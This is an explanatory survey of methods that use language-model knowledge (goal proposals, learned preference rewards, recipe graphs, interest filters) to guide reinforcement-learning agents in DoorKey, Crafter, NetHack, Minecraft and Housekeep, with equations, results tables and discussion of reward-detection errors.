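# Using language-model knowledge to guide low-level reinforcement learning agents

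## What a low-level agent lacks and what a language model knows

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then tune it to follow instructions. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used language models to guide RL agents in video games and simulated houses, because the two have different strengths. RL can teach an agent to control individual keystrokes or motor signals, but the agent starts with no information about what is worth doing. A language model has learned much of what people have written about keys, doors, food and danger, though that text rarely specifies which button to press next in a particular game.

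### The learning loop and the locked door

At each step, an RL agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a camera view. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action from what it has observed, assigns a probability to every available action. The agent takes one, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a little below 1 so that near rewards count more than distant ones. The actions here are low-level, meaning the smallest the agent can take, such as one keystroke, one step or one motor signal. The task reward is whatever the environment or its designer gives for the task itself, such as the game score.

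This works well when rewards come often, but they are rare in DoorKey, a small grid world split into two rooms by a wall. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door in the wall and reach a green square on the far side. It is rewarded only for reaching the square, according to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The commands for picking up and opening also rarely do anything. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that picking up has an effect only in the few states where the agent stands correctly in front of the key, and opening has an effect in exactly one state.

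Suppose such a task needed one exact sequence of twenty commands, with six commands to choose from at each step. Random play would hit it about once in 3.7 million billion tries. The real odds are far better because many routes lead to the door, but they shrink by the same kind of multiplication as the grid grows. Until the agent first succeeds, it has no reward to learn from. If it picks up the key and then wanders off, it earns the same as if it had never found the key.

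Designers often make up for this missing knowledge by adding rewards by hand. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), the agent gets 0.2 for taking the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal, plus 0.01 for each step towards the current target. Someone who already knows what keys are for has to design these rewards, and has to do it again for every new task. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) start from the same example in *Motif*. They point out that an agent finding its first key cannot tell that the key matters, although a human can, and that writing down such knowledge for each task does not scale.

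### Paying the agent for novelty

The older remedy, which requires no knowledge of keys, is to add an intrinsic reward, a reward outside the task that encourages exploration or useful behaviour. The most common kind is a novelty bonus, which the agent gets for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. If e is the task reward and i is the bonus, the agent learns from e + i. In a small world, i can be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 1/2 on the fourth.

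Counting visits to each screen fails when almost every screen is different. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other is trained on the agent's observations to copy the first one's outputs. The second network's error is the agent's bonus, which is low on familiar screens and high on unfamiliar ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards lie hundreds of steps apart, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents given only the bonus, without the game score, still found more than half the rooms. But new rooms in this game lie behind locked doors, so looking for them also leads the agent to collect keys.

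Curiosity does not always lead an agent toward reward. The standard thought experiment is a television showing random noise, which stays interesting to a curious agent because the agent can never learn to predict it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test of this with a television in a maze and an action that changes the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some long runs eventually reached the goal consistently. The two-network method largely avoids this problem because its prediction task contains no randomness. It is still subject to what *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls the curse of curiosity, in which an agent may spend its whole lifetime gathering information irrelevant to reward. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, give the example of an agent that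 works through every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house.

Experiments in two games support this. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, Hafner (2021) trained an agent in the survival game Crafter for a million steps with the two-network bonus as its only reward. It scored 2.0%, compared with 1.6% for random play and 50.5% for human experts. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) added the same bonus to the task reward in the dungeon game NetHack. On the task of finding the stairs, the bonus raised the success rate by 16 percentage points for one type of character and lowered it by 13 for another. It made the agents consistently worse at the eating task. Their explanation is that NetHack is so varied that the agent is nearly always in a novel state, so novelty doesn't distinguish one state from another.

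### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

People explore differently, and Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of the difference comes from prior knowledge. They built a browser game like Montezuma's Revenge, in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, takes a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the game several times, each time hiding one kind of knowledge while keeping the layout, reward and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, played each version. Players were told to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, but not what finishing meant.

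| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meanings masked: objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings reversed: enemies look like coins, the key and door like hazards | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Objects masked: plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
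| Affordances masked: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Affordances and similarity masked: no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All of this object knowledge hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

An affordance is an action that an object allows, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder. Turning the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, slowed players less, with times close to 3 minutes.

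The order in which people visited objects shows how the knowledge helps. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. Players who recognised a key had worked out where the reward lay before earning any, which the DoorKey agent cannot do. Giving objects false meanings hurt players more than removing their meanings. The most damaging single loss was of a more general expectation, that things which stand out from their background are worth approaching. The second most damaging was the loss of similarity, the expectation that things which look alike behave alike. The 20-minute figure for the hardest version probably understates the time players needed, because many quit, the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and play stopped at 30 minutes.

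RL agents could not solve this game, so the comparison with machines uses a simpler game in two versions, one with ordinary pictures and one with uninformative textures. Forty people finished the ordinary version in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses; another forty took two minutes and 6,500 presses on the textured version. An agent with a curiosity bonus took about 4 million actions on either version. Further redrawings that removed meanings, objects and affordances did not affect the agent's performance. Masking similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to its convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image alike. The agent's figures are averages over five successful runs, so if anything they understate the number of actions it needs.

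Redrawing the simple game made people take about twice as long, but the agent still needed about 600 times as many actions as people did on the redrawn version. People playing that version could still use knowledge that the new pictures didn't hide, such as that arrow keys move figures, things fall, and games have goals. Teaching an agent what keys and ladders mean would close some of the gap, but perhaps not the largest part.

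Such knowledge does not always help. In one small game, a robot stood near a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

People brought to these games a common-sense prior, which is an expectation, held before any experience of the environment, about which things matter and which actions make sense. There is now good evidence that language models have something that serves the same purpose. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) short clips of an agent's past attempts at DoorKey and other tasks, and had it score them for meaningful behaviour. The agent then practised more often on the high-scoring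 clips. On the largest DoorKey grid, success rose from 0.24 with ordinary practice to 0.92. They then repeated Dubey's masking on the model's clips, leaving the agent's own observations unchanged, and found that the gain depended on the model recognising objects such as keys. Learning slowed markedly when pictures were swapped so that traps looked like goals. When noise patterns replaced the objects, the method did no better than a standard one that uses no vision-language model.

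Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, compared people with language-model agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. People thinking aloud drew on outside knowledge in 37 of 144 successful games, and language-model agents did so in 26 of 119. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from Mario, and one model likened its game to peg solitaire. The counts depend on what each player put into words, but both people and models clearly drew on outside knowledge.

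### Three test environments

Most of the founding experiments took place in three environments, chosen because common sense ought to help there.

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a dungeon game that draws its world in text symbols. The hero descends through more than 50 levels, which the game generates afresh each time, to fetch the Amulet of Yendor and escape with it. Küttler and colleagues' version for RL research has 93 actions, 16 for movement and 77 for commands such as eating, opening, kicking and praying. Players meet hundreds of kinds of monsters and items, and winning takes tens or hundreds of thousands of turns. *BALROG* (2024) notes that mastery can take a person years, even with the game's large online wiki. NetHack suits this research partly because much of what a player needs to know is written down in that wiki. The game also prints short messages about events, on 10% to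 20% of screens by Klissarov and colleagues' count. These serve as ready-made captions, short texts that describe what the agent sees or what has just happened.

Researchers usually set agents smaller tasks than winning the game, such as reaching the stairs, raising the score or finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. After a billion training steps, the 2020 agents reached the stairs in 50% to 80% of games, depending on the character they played, and found the Oracle once.

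Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The player sees a small patch of a world that differs in every game, and has to keep up its food, water and rest while it gathers materials, makes tools and fends off zombies. Hafner defined 22 achievements, from drinking water to collecting a diamond, and many depend on others. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace, which requires stone, which requires a wooden pickaxe. An agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in a game, and gains or loses a tenth of a point with each unit of health. The score quoted above is a geometric mean of the success rates on all 22 achievements, so collecting a rare diamond raises it more than collecting more wood. The game's 17 actions are not very low-level. Du and colleagues observe that a single "do" command attacks when the player faces a zombie and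 eats when the player faces a plant, which already builds in a good deal of human knowledge.

*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) puts a simulated robot in an untidy house without instructions. The researchers asked 372 people where household objects belong and where they turn up before tidying, for 1,799 objects in 268 categories. A place counts as correct if more than half of the people who judged it said it was. The robot can move forward 25 centimetres, turn or tilt its head by 10 degrees, and pick up or put down whatever is in front of it. These actions carry no information about where objects belong, so the robot needs common sense to know that a lunch box belongs in the kitchen.

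Housekeep also favours the methods under test because it measures success by agreement with majority opinion about tidiness, which language models pick up from text. Du and colleagues say they chose it as a domain where sensible exploration helps. Good results there show that the knowledge can guide the robot's actions, but they are weaker evidence about tasks whose answers people have not written down.

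### From words to keystrokes

A language model takes in and returns words, while the agent takes in pixels or symbols and returns keystrokes. Captions can turn what happens in the game into text for the model. Turning the model's knowledge into keystrokes is harder, because knowing that keys open doors is not enough to choose which of 93 commands to give next. Early attempts to have the model choose every keystroke itself in NetHack went badly. The approach has since improved a great deal in some games. Liu and colleagues report that language models with well-designed supporting software now nearly solve the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which players control with key presses and clicks. But this approach requires consulting a large model at every step, and a NetHack game has tens of thousands of steps.

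The alternative is to let RL choose the low-level actions and use the language model's knowledge elsewhere. Sharony and colleagues sort earlier work by whether the model shapes what the agent is rewarded for, where it searches or how it acts. *MIRA* (2026) groups the work similarly and separates rewards based on a model's direct judgements from rewards the model writes as program code. In DoorKey, the language model could propose the goal "pick up the key", and the agent would earn a reward whenever a caption of its behaviour matched. The model could also compare two captions, one about finding a key and one about bumping into a wall, and its preferences could train a reward model, a network that turns such judgements into a numerical reward. It could also write the reward function itself, as a designer does when setting 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door. The knowledge might also go into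 skills, which are reusable policies for one kind of behaviour with rules for when each may start and when it stops. One skill could fetch keys and another could open doors, and the language model could choose which to use first. The knowledge might also change action preferences directly, making "pick up" more likely when a key lies ahead.

These methods require the model to have different kinds of knowledge. Proposing a goal or judging a caption doesn't require knowing that the agent has a keyboard. Klissarov and colleagues chose judging partly for that reason, on the principle that evaluating is often easier than generating. Writing reward code requires knowing which variables the game exposes. Recommending actions requires knowing what each command does in the current situation, which is the knowledge least likely to be in the model's training text.

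## Goals proposed by a language model

In 2023, Du and colleagues used a language model to propose goals for RL agents, a method they called ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models). The agents first play without any task reward and earn an intrinsic reward for achieving the proposed goals. Du and colleagues hoped that agents that had already learned to chop trees and place tables would learn later tasks quickly. For this to work, the goals must be varied, sensible ("drink water" rather than "walk into lava") and possible at the moment ("chop a tree" only when a tree is in view).

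### One step of ELLM

Each step begins with a caption of the current state. In Crafter, a program reads the simulator's map and lists the kinds of things in view, the contents of the inventory and any need, such as food, that has dropped below its maximum. The caption goes into a prompt along with the verbs but not the nouns that the game allows, two sample answers and the question "What do you do?" Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, returns a short list of goals. The program drops any goal that the agent has already achieved in the current game.

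The agent then acts, and a second captioner describes what it has just done. In Crafter this caption is simply the verb and noun of the action, such as "eat cow". To compare the caption with the goals, ELLM uses SentenceBERT, a network that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, or vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If E(c) is the vector for the caption and E(g) the vector for a goal, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

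Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

With goals g₁ to gₖ on the list and a threshold T, the reward r is

r = the largest of Δ(c, g₁), …, Δ(c, gₖ), if it exceeds T; otherwise r = 0.

This example of one step uses invented numbers. The agent sees water, a tree and a cow, and is facing the cow. The model suggests "chop tree", "drink water" and "eat cow", but the agent chopped a tree earlier in the game, so "chop tree" is removed. The threshold T is 0.9. If the agent chooses "eat cow", the caption matches a goal exactly, so the similarity is 1 and the agent earns a reward of 1. "Eat cow" then stays off the list until the next game. If the agent chooses "attack cow" instead, the similarity might be 0.75 to "eat cow" and 0.2 to "drink water". Neither exceeds 0.9, so the agent earns nothing. With T at 0.5, it would have earned 0.75 without eating the cow.

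Rewarding each goal only once per game was essential. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, agents learned to repeat a few easy goals and stopped exploring. Querying the language model at every step of a five-million-step run would have taken 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars, so they stored its answers and reused them whenever the same caption appeared again.

### What the agents learned in Crafter

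Du and colleagues changed Crafter before testing the method. They replaced the all-purpose "do" command with verb-noun combinations, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent try to eat a zombie or drink a furnace. This made exploration harder, but it also meant that common sense could rule out more actions. They also simplified the game by having the agent do more damage to enemies and making a crafting table require one piece of wood instead of two. The methods still ranked in the same order without these simplifications.

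The model's suggestions were mostly good, as the table shows. The last column breaks down the goals for which agents earned rewards.

| Kind of goal | Examples | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | chop tree, attack skeleton | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | mine grass, attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
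| Not allowed by the game | make path, place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Agents trained this way unlocked about 6 of the 22 achievements per game. An agent that received only valid goals, with exact detection of success, unlocked about 9, and agents that explored for novelty unlocked fewer than 3. One of the novelty agents scored this low even though it earned a reward for every new combination of verb and noun, sensible or not, and a program detected each success exactly. The advantage over the novelty agents therefore came from which goals the model chose, not merely from having goals in words.

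Du and colleagues then tested whether this early practice helped with particular tasks. Training the same policy further on a new task worked badly in Crafter, because agents soon forgot even how to move and interact with objects. They had more success when they trained a new agent and let the old policy choose half of its exploratory actions. With this approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, though results varied widely between tasks and between runs.

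The model's suggested goals never included making a wooden pickaxe, so agents received no reward for making one. Without one, they could not mine stone or reach the deeper part of the game. Novelty bonuses avoid this problem because they reward new events whether or not anyone anticipated them. Du and colleagues suggest combining these bonuses with the model's goals.

The prompt also helped the language model suggest good goals. Its sample answers named seven goals, six of which were among the ten good goals for which agents earned rewards. In a preliminary experiment, a prompt with a single short example and more written instructions lowered the share of good suggestions to 34.1%, but agents explored about as well as with the original prompt. Agents apparently don't need most suggestions to be good, provided that enough are useful and agents aren't repeatedly rewarded for the bad ones.

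### Tidying rooms

Crafter's verb-noun actions are much higher-level than keystrokes, so the Housekeep experiments are a better test of low-level control. Du and colleagues used four single-room scenes, each with five misplaced objects. For each object and each place the robot had seen, they asked InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, whether the object belonged there. The robot earned rewards for picking up an object the model had classified as misplaced and for putting it somewhere the model had classified as suitable. The robot had to find the sequence of steps, turns and head tilts by itself.

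In every scene, the model correctly rejected at least 87% of the wrong places for objects. It was less reliable at recognising the right places, identifying 85.7%, 87.5%, 50% and 66.7% of them in the four scenes. In three scenes, ELLM agents put more objects where they belonged than agents exploring for novelty did. Their lead was much larger in the first two scenes, where the model recognised most of the right places. Four scenes are too few to establish a relationship, but this pattern would be expected if errors in the model's suggestions carried over into the agents' behaviour. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, the model classed the living-room table as a right place for a vase, but the people surveyed for Housekeep did not.

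### When the text matches the wrong event

Almost a third of the goals that earned rewards in Crafter went against common sense, twice their share of the language model's suggestions. This is partly because goals the game doesn't allow can never earn rewards, and goals that don't fit the situation rarely do. But removing those two kinds of bad suggestion would have raised the share of nonsensical goals only to about 20%, so agents apparently achieved nonsensical goals more readily than good ones. Nonsensical goals could be easy to achieve because Du and colleagues counted a goal as achieved when the agent attempted the action in front of the right object. For example, an agent that tried to mine grass while facing grass had achieved "mine grass".

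These results used captions taken from the game's own data. Outside a simulator, a captioner has to work from images, so Du and colleagues trained one on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. Because people phrase things in many ways, the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. The system then missed 11% of real achievements on average, and missed "chop grass" every time because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) instead of the action. It also often gave rewards for things that had not happened, especially when two phrases shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". An agent that chopped a tree would usually earn the reward for chopping grass too. Agents trained with this captioner did somewhat worse but still explored fairly well.

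Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found much more serious damage. They used vision-language models to reward agents according to how closely images or video of their behaviour matched a written instruction. One of their systems was a variant of ELLM that took its instructions from an expert's list instead of a language model, so poor suggestions could not explain its results. In Crafter with the original actions, it scored only 10.8, while the same learning algorithm scored 16.8 without any extra reward and 19.7 with a novelty bonus.

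They trace this to two properties of cosine similarity. It responds to shared words more than to outcomes, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" score as very similar. It is also insensitive to the order and completeness of steps, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can earn a reward for just picking up the tool. When Huang and colleagues reversed recordings of correct behaviour, cut them short or put "do not" in front of the instruction, the similarity scores stayed high. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

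They tested which kind of error does more harm by taking a detector that recognised every subgoal correctly and damaging it in two ways. One version failed to reward some of the correct states. The other rewarded all of them but also gave a small one-time reward of 0.1 at some irrelevant locations. Learning suffered more with the second version. Their theoretical argument supports this result. It treats an extra reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to the final goal. If the estimate is too low, their bound on the resulting error in the policy doesn't change, but if it is too high, the bound loosens. In DoorKey, for example, an agent that gets no reward for finding the key can still discover that keys open doors, but a reward for standing near the key gives it a reason to stay there.

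Their remedy rewards each instruction at most once, and only when the similarity exceeds a threshold calibrated on correct examples. It also subtracts how often the instruction has recently seemed fulfilled, so a detector that fires constantly earns little reward. This raised the ELLM variant's score from 19.4 to 33.6 in a grid-world navigation task but lowered it from 10.8 to 9.42 in Crafter. Adding a novelty bonus brought the Crafter score to 13.1, still below what the agent achieved with no similarity reward.

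An earlier study had given a more encouraging picture. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents at Google DeepMind using only rewards from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They asked whether an image fitted the goal better than it fitted other possible goals. If s(o, l) is the similarity between image o and goal l, the estimated probability that the agent has achieved the goal is

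p = exp(s(o, l)/τ) / Σ exp(s(o, l′)/τ),

where the sum runs over the goal and a fixed set of alternatives l′, and τ controls how strongly small differences count. The agent earned 1 if p exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. In a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, true success rose along with this reward, although a gap remained between the two. Within their training budget, Baumli and colleagues saw no reward exploitation, which would have shown up as a rising CLIP reward with falling true success.

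These results are compatible. A single image can show whether an agent has lifted an object or opened an app, whereas Huang and colleagues' tasks involved long sequences whose order mattered. Baumli and colleagues' agents also had little chance to accumulate false rewards, because the first reward ended the attempt. Their finding is limited to the length of their training runs, and agents trained for longer might have found errors that these agents did not. In their experiments, increasing the model's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the rewards more accurate and the agents more successful.

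False positives remain a problem with newer models that answer questions about video directly. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved a robot arm's policy by training it on successful attempts, including imagined ones generated by a video model. They used a vision-language model to judge which attempts had succeeded. When asked for a plain yes or no on 40 hand-labelled attempts, it classified 23 as successes, 8 of them wrongly. They then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives. This threshold also discards some real successes, but that matters little when a video model can generate 500 more attempts per task. After two rounds of training, the robot's average success rate on five tasks, including stacking blocks and opening books, rose from 46% to 87%. Guo and colleagues did not measure how much of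 this gain was due to the threshold.

### Testing the model's guesses in Minecraft

A stricter threshold doesn't help when the suggestion is wrong or missing. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, dealt with that problem by treating the model's knowledge as guesses for the agent to check. Their agent, DECKARD, learns to make items in Minecraft, where making a stone pickaxe requires first obtaining logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and cobblestone.

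DECKARD consults its language model, Codex, only once, before training. Codex lists the ingredients and tools needed for each of 391 items, and a program joins these into a graph with arrows from each requirement to the items that need it. Codex's recipes were exactly right for only 55% of all items and 69% of the 37 items involved in making tools. Wrong quantities were the most common error.

Training then alternates between two phases. In the "Dream" phase, the agent looks for items it has never obtained but should be able to reach according to the graph. If it has a target, it considers only items on the predicted path to that target, so an agent working towards a wooden pickaxe will try to make sticks and ignore doors. In the "Wake" phase, it collects the required items it has already learned to obtain, then explores until it gets the new item or runs out of time. When it succeeds, it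 records how it got the item and begins training a separate policy for it. If every promising item has failed a set number of times, it starts exploring from any item it can already obtain. This lets it recover from errors that would have blocked ELLM permanently. For instance, Codex wrongly predicted that glass can be collected without tools or crafting, but DECKARD eventually made glass and corrected the graph.

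It also avoids the problem of matching one phrase to another, because the agent receives a subgoal's reward when the item appears in its inventory.

With the graph, the agent learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million without it. The unguided agent was slower mainly because it trained policies for collecting about fifteen materials, most of which it didn't need for the pickaxe. Once trained, both agents succeeded equally often, so the model's knowledge sped up learning but didn't improve the final policy. Nottingham and colleagues also took a perfect graph and added false requirements or deleted real ones. Even with many such errors, the guided agent learned faster than the unguided one.

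DECKARD, however, started with policies adapted from VPT, a network trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, and it could craft an item with a single command instead of a series of clicks. The result shows how much guessed recipes can help an agent that can already move about and chop wood. It is weaker evidence of how much they would help an agent that still has to learn those skills.

### Goal guidance in Crafter since 2025

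More recent work on Crafter still checks goals against experience and uses newer language models. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) also builds a graph of subgoals, but extracts it from the paper that introduced Crafter and from part of the game's source code. Each subgoal comes with its requirements and the change it should produce. Three copies of a language model then plan together. One proposes several plans, one criticises them, and one writes a final plan of three subgoals.

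A program compares the captions before and after each action to see whether a subgoal's expected change has occurred. If so, the agent receives an extra reward, but only the first time within each plan. The program also tracks each subgoal's success rate, which is the number of times the agent has achieved it divided by the number of times it has appeared in a plan. The planners receive these rates and favour subgoals the agent can achieve, so the plans become harder as it improves.

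*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents SGRL, a method that queries the language model less often. The language model writes a program that takes a caption and returns three goals with priorities. The program runs at every step without querying the model, which revises the priorities every two million steps. Another model marks which actions suit each goal, and the agent's policy can be restricted to those actions. Training starts without this restriction, which tightens until 40% of the way through and then loosens until it disappears at 80%. A permanent restriction worked well early on but gave a lower final score, probably because it also made the model's mistakes permanent.

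The table gives Crafter scores from both studies. Qi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of Crafter. PPO is a standard RL algorithm, run here without a language model. AdaRefiner, a 2024 method, uses feedback from the agent to revise the goals a language model proposes.

| Method | Crafter, 1 million steps | Crafter, 5 million steps | Craftax-Classic, 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
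| Subgoal graph with three planners | 17.6% | 29.6% | – |
| SGRL | – | – | 33.8% |
| AdaRefiner | 14.3% | 26.8% | 28.5% |
| ELLM with a newer language model | – | – | 28.4% |
| PPO, best version reported | 14.9% | – | 24.8% |
| Human experts | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

SGRL first collected a diamond after about 3.7 million steps, and none of its three competitors did so within five million. With ten million steps, it reached 43.9%. ELLM, the older method, shows a smaller benefit. It leads PPO by 3.6 points, while PPO's results had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across five runs. Qi and colleagues queried ELLM's model only once every 200 steps to save time and money, so they did not test the method exactly as Du and colleagues designed it.

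Comparing methods by steps also leaves out the time spent consulting a language model. PPO ran at about 13,500 steps per second, SGRL at 1,850 and ELLM at 90. In the time SGRL takes to run five million steps, PPO could run more than 35 million. This guidance is therefore most valuable where steps are slow to collect, as on a real robot, and less valuable in a game that a computer can run thousands of times faster than a person plays.

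Most of the gain in Fan and colleagues' method came from documents about the game. When they removed the graph and the facts about objects in the game, the score at one million steps fell from 17.6% to 13.1%, below the best PPO result, so the language model's general knowledge was not enough to help. The agent's own experience contributed less, since switching off the updates to the success rates lowered the score by only 0.8 points. Giving the agent extra reward every time it achieved a subgoal led to a score of 15.5%, slightly worse than giving no extra reward (16.1%). As in ELLM, repeated rewards seem to have encouraged agents to repeat what they could already do.

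### Choosing tasks for interest

An agent that trains for a long time will have a different problem, because too many goals are sensible. It could practise collecting one piece of wood, then two, then three. One common way to choose is by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. A program keeps two running averages of the success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly, and picks tasks where they differ. This avoids tasks that the agent has mastered and tasks that it can't yet do at all. But an agent can keep making progress forever on trivial variations of the same task.

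Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, use a language model to filter out boring tasks. They argue that every formula for interest so far has failed because agents find ways to satisfy it without doing anything interesting. They add that people recognise an interesting task when they see one and have written a great deal about what interests them. Their system gives the model a list of tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. It then multiplies the weight of each task the model classifies as boring by 0.001 before choosing what the agent will practise.

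The Crafter experiment mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. If the agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the difficult ones, it would spend 86% of its practice on boring tasks when they were chosen by learning progress alone. Adding the filter would reduce this to 0.6% if the language model classified every task correctly. Agents trained with the filter did better than agents whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone or at random. This was true in Crafter, a grid world with written instructions, and a set of realistic simulated rooms.

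The Crafter test was fairly easy for the model, though. The researchers had decided in advance which 15 tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were the same tasks with different numbers. Recognising such repetition takes much less judgement than predicting which of two unfamiliar skills will be useful later. The objection to formulas may also apply to a language model's opinions, since a system that searches hard enough for tasks the model calls interesting may find some that people would consider uninteresting.

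*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the successor to OMNI, generates new tasks instead of choosing them from a fixed list. Given a sample of tasks that agents have learned or failed, a language model describes a new one and writes the program for it, including the simulated world, the reward and the rule for when an attempt ends. If the program doesn't run, the model can try up to five times to fix it. A second query then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting.

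An RL agent then trains on the task, and an automatic detector decides whether it has succeeded. The task goes into the archive as learned or, after several revised attempts, as failed. The archived failures show the language model what is still too difficult. In principle, the method could create any task that a computer can simulate, from crossing a bridge with moving segments to solving a logic puzzle. But the 2024 version only wrote tasks for one physics simulator, and it trained a separate agent on each task to control a small wheeled robot that could move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump or do nothing.

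## Rewards learned from a language model's judgements

A system that proposes goals must also detect when the agent has reached them, and faulty detection caused much of the trouble with ELLM and similar methods. *Motif* (Klissarov et al., 2023) does not use goals. A language model compares two short messages from NetHack and picks the one that suggests better play. A small network learns to predict these choices, and the agent receives the network's output as an intrinsic reward. Several later methods follow the same pattern using images.

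### From choices to a reward

Motif has three phases: annotation, reward training and reinforcement learning. To collect messages for annotation, Klissarov and colleagues trained ordinary RL agents to maximise the game score for a billion steps, recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps, and repeated the process ten times. They drew 500,000 pairs from the resulting 10 million or so observations, and kept no record of the agents' actions or rewards.

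Llama 2 70B, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, then judged each pair. Its instructions were to describe what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and answer 1, 2 or none. The standard prompt also included a one-sentence hint to prefer agents that raised their score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. If a program found no answer in the output, it prompted the model again, and dropped the pair if there was still no answer.

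In the second phase, a reward model learns to give each message m a number r(m) that agrees with these choices. It treats the probability that the language model prefers message a to message b as

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. If r(a) is 1.2 and r(b) is 0.2, the predicted probability of choosing a is 0.73. Two messages with equal rewards give 0.5. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, depends on the answer:

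- if the language model chose a: −log P(a ≻ b)
- if it chose b: −log P(b ≻ a)
- if it chose neither: −½ [log P(a ≻ b) + log P(b ≻ a)]

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the language model chose a and 1.31 if it chose b. If it answered "none", the loss is 0.81, which would fall to 0.69 if the two rewards were equal. Training therefore pushes the rewards apart when the language model chooses one message and together when it answers "none". The reward model reads the message character by character, so it can also score messages that the language model never judged.

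The third phase is ordinary RL, but the raw rewards need some treatment first. Only differences between rewards affect the loss, so their zero point is arbitrary. Klissarov and colleagues rescale them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then compute

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε; otherwise r_int(m) = 0

Here N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and ε is the median reward, so messages in the lower half get no reward. The threshold removes a lot of noise from doubtful judgements, but it also removes some real information, since a message about growing hungry no longer penalises the agent.

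If "The door opens." has a rescaled reward of 1.2, the agent earns 1.2 the first time it reads the message in a game, 1.2/8 = 0.15 the second time and 1.2/27, or about 0.04, the third time. However often it opens doors, it can never earn more than about 1.44 in total from this message, because the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … never exceeds 1.21. Without the division, it would earn 120 from opening doors a hundred times.

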